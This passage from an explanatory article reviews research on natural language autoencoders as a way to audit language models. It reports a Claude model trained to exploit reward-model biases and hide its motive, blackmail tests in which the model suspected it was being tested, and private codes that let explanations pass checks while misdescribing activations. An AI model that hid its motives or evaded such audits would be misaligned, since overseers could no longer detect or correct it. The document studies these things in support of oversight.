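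Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed them the other way. It also tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all these changes too. Some of the explanations named the benchmark's format, which fits Šekrst and Geld's reading as well as Anthropic's.

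A lack of such signs isn't reassuring either. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, the explanations indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model's own written reasoning did. Even where the model wrote that it suspected a test, the explanations of the adjacent tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

### A model trained to hide its motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common reason for these behaviors.

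According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

Some explanations named the fictional study, although the NLA's training text contained nothing about it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights held what that model had learned from the documents. An activation about chocolate might have been enough for the verbalizer to name the study using what was in its own weights. An auditor would find the clue useful either way, but it doesn't show that the activation contained the motive.

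### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain made-up details. The explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. An explanation of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. They also found that the overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same during training.

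Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support most of the claims, from 76.3% for the best NLA to 92.6% for the worst. These figures don't measure faithfulness directly, because a claim about the model's own processing could be true without any support in the text.

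The explanations were also informative enough that another language model, reading only the explanation, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates in 96.6% to 99.0% of cases. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its explanation correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are false, though "Gellell" and "Ellzell" are close enough to "Grizzell" that they may have helped the reconstructor.

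### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's central objection to NLAs is that a text can misdescribe what an activation represents and still contain enough information to reconstruct the activation.

Suppose the bank's model has an activation of (1, 0) for every applicant from a poor district and (0, 1) for everyone else. The verbalizer writes "low income" for the first and "high income" for the second. The reconstructor learns to turn "low income" into (1, 0) and "high income" into (0, 1), so the error is zero and the FVE is 1. But the explanations are wrong, because the activation represents the applicant's district, not their income. "Poor district" would score the same as "low income", so the reconstruction reward doesn't favour the correct explanation. The penalty for departing from the warm start might even favour "low income", since a model guessing why an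 applicant was refused would probably write that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But the bank's verbalizer would still pass these tests, because "low income" keeps its meaning when translated into French.

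An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, supports the objection more directly. They gave one NLA a normal warm start and another a warm start on implausible claims. After training, the two had almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. This suggests that two NLAs can have similar reconstruction scores but give very different explanations.

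### One changed claim

In a draft from October 2026, Denamganaï tested whether a true explanation scores better than a nearly identical false one. The target model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the explanations came from a released NLA for it. Denamganaï used the NLA's reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. It rebuilt an activation from each explanation, and the score was the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation and the real one. This setup should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the score used the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

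In all 320 comparisons across 40 conversations, the right explanation scored higher than one written for another conversation. The original explanations also identified the right activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance.

Another language model then rewrote the explanations to make one claim false. In one example, it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The falsified explanations still picked out the right activation in 94.9% of cases. The false claim increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by only 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 23.86 degrees for an explanation of a different activation. The original scored better than the falsified version 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), so the true rate could be no better than chance.

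The tiny increase has a geometric explanation. Even with the original explanation, the reconstructor missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved its estimate by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating these angles as the sides of a right-angled triangle gives

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

so the error grows by about 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a falsehood in the original wording.

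An important weakness of the experiment is that Denamganaï had to assume the unedited explanation was true. Lek and colleagues found no support in the source text for 92.6% of the claims that Anthropic's released NLA made for the same target. If "trademark" was already wrong, the experiment compared two false claims, and a result near chance would be unsurprising. But the near-identical retrieval rates still show that changing a specific claim hardly affects identification, whichever version is true.

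The falsified claims were also only about the conversation, which someone could check by reading it. Claims about the model's plans or intentions might do better or worse, but testing them would require knowing those plans or intentions independently.

### Conveying the gist

In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, had described two ways for an NLA to pass the reconstruction test without making true claims. The first is to convey the gist of the text. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA's explanations, changed each to a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The score was

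r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the similarity between the rebuilt and real activations and c₀ is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. The original explanations scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered this by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. The score also survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on the general subject much more than on specific facts.

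The 2.1% is a lower bound because, in a check, the method detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activations. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation, since a classifier trained to read activations was also about three times less accurate on them than on the gist. If so, the verbalizer was inventing details to fill gaps in its evidence, and the reconstruction score didn't discourage this.

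An explanation can also score quite well by quoting a short piece of the source text, without describing anything the model does with it. This is a version of the objection to activation oracles that an explainer may only be recovering the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on activations from Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA they studied.

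### Private codes

The second way to pass is a private code, a false statement that the reconstructor has learned to treat as a signal for something else, like the bank's "low income". Dingeto looked for such codes by training small models on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard NLA training. In one run, the verbalizer stated a detail that the target model hadn't yet read, so the statement couldn't describe the activation, but the reconstructor still relied on it.

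Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by switching to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. With the original reconstructor, changing a coded detail harmed the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases. With the new one, it did so in only 8% to 23%, while true claims kept their effect.

Denamganaï looked for private conventions in the released Qwen NLA and found little sign of them. When another model reworded an explanation without changing its meaning, the typical loss was only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation. But rewording, like the French translations, keeps the claims, so this test can't rule out a code made of false claims. Denamganaï also describes work by Anurin, who gave one model's explanations to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the loss was equal to about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement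 learning. Some of that gain may therefore have depended on conventions between the original pair, though differences between the models could also explain the loss.

Dingeto's experiments used very small, artificial settings, so they show that the training objective allows these codes but not how often large NLAs produce them. The test with a new reconstructor would be a sensible addition to any report of an NLA's score.

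### Repeated claims and rewards for accuracy

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend giving more weight to claims that recur. When they compared explanations of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

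Checking for repetition filters out random inventions but not consistent mistakes, as with repeated answers from an activation oracle. The evidence for both patterns comes only from claims about the text, so it isn't clear that repeated claims about a model's reasoning are more reliable than unrepeated ones.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding accuracy directly. A language model judged each explanation against the source text and several continuations written by the target, and the verbalizer earned more for correct specific claims and less for false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims but became vague. For example, the standard NLA described a notice about Korean classes by inventing events at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the rewarded version wrote of a "likely university setting".

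Using the reward only for the last 50 rounds of training worked better. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, vagueness rose only a little, and most other abilities were unaffected. But the judge neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them, so the improvement applies to claims that a reader could already verify.

### Training on distributions of activations

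In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed changing what the reconstructor does. When an explanation fits several activations, the best single estimate lies in the direction of their average, μ, and the expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing north, south, east and west. The explanation "east or west" correctly rules out two of them. But the average activation is zero with or without the explanation, so the expected error stays at 2 and the explanation receives no credit.

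The Flow-NLA method adds random noise to the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove it. If the noisy activation lies between north and east, the explanation "east or west" rules out north and makes the right answer easier to recover. The verbalizer's reward adds up this help across many noise levels, so true but partial information can increase the reward.

Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models. The table gives the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support, the average number of writing defects per explanation, and how often a reader model picked the true continuation.

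| Target model | Method | Unsupported claims | Writing defects | Continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 96.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 96.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 95.4% |

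With standard training, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate in its Claude models. With Flow-NLA, the rate stayed near or below its starting level. This is a clear improvement and loses little information, but at least three in five claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours predicting the activation over making supported claims. Flow-NLA, too, would score "low income" as highly as "poor district".

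### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy changes the target model instead. His method, RECAP, adds simple classifiers during the target's training. Each reads the activations and predicts a chosen fact about the text, such as whether a given word has appeared. The target then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets the weight of the second term. Dingeto calls this decodability supervision, because it rewards the target for keeping the chosen facts easy to decode from its activations.

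In the artificial settings, new NLAs trained on these targets stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the share of true statements rose from 6% to between 44% and 46%. A separate classifier that read the activations ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP, so it could check what the NLA wrote.

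This gives readers a check that doesn't depend on the reconstructor, but only for facts chosen in advance. It also has to be done while the target is training, so it can't help with a finished model. It doesn't show that the target uses the chosen facts, either. When Dingeto altered the activations that held them, the target's behaviour barely changed.

### Tests modelled on audits

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) judge NLAs by what they help an auditor find out about Qwen3-8B. One set of tests covered things the model might infer but not report reliably, such as a writer's native language or a book's publication period. The researchers asked Qwen about these using 32 phrasings. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately after reading NLA explanations than after reading the original text.

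This partly answers the worry that explainers only recover the input, since the explanations gave Qwen something it had not extracted from the text itself. They might be unnecessary for a stronger reader, as Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, some kept rising, including the score for finding a word that a model had learned to conceal. Others levelled off or fell, even though reconstruction continued to improve. NLAs became worse at revealing a book's historical period and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation. The NLA with the best reconstruction score could therefore be worse than others for some audits.

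The test closest to faithfulness was whether a language model could tell from the NLA's explanation if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When Qwen chose the marked option, the researchers removed the hint and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the hint had influenced it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, the hint hadn't. The language model tried to identify which had happened by reading the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last mark.

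Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes to the NLA's design helped much. Bazzani and Mossing think a model's activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, in which NLAs predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone did. An NLA for the bank's model might therefore mention the applicant's postcode and still leave the inspector unsure whether the refusal depended on it.
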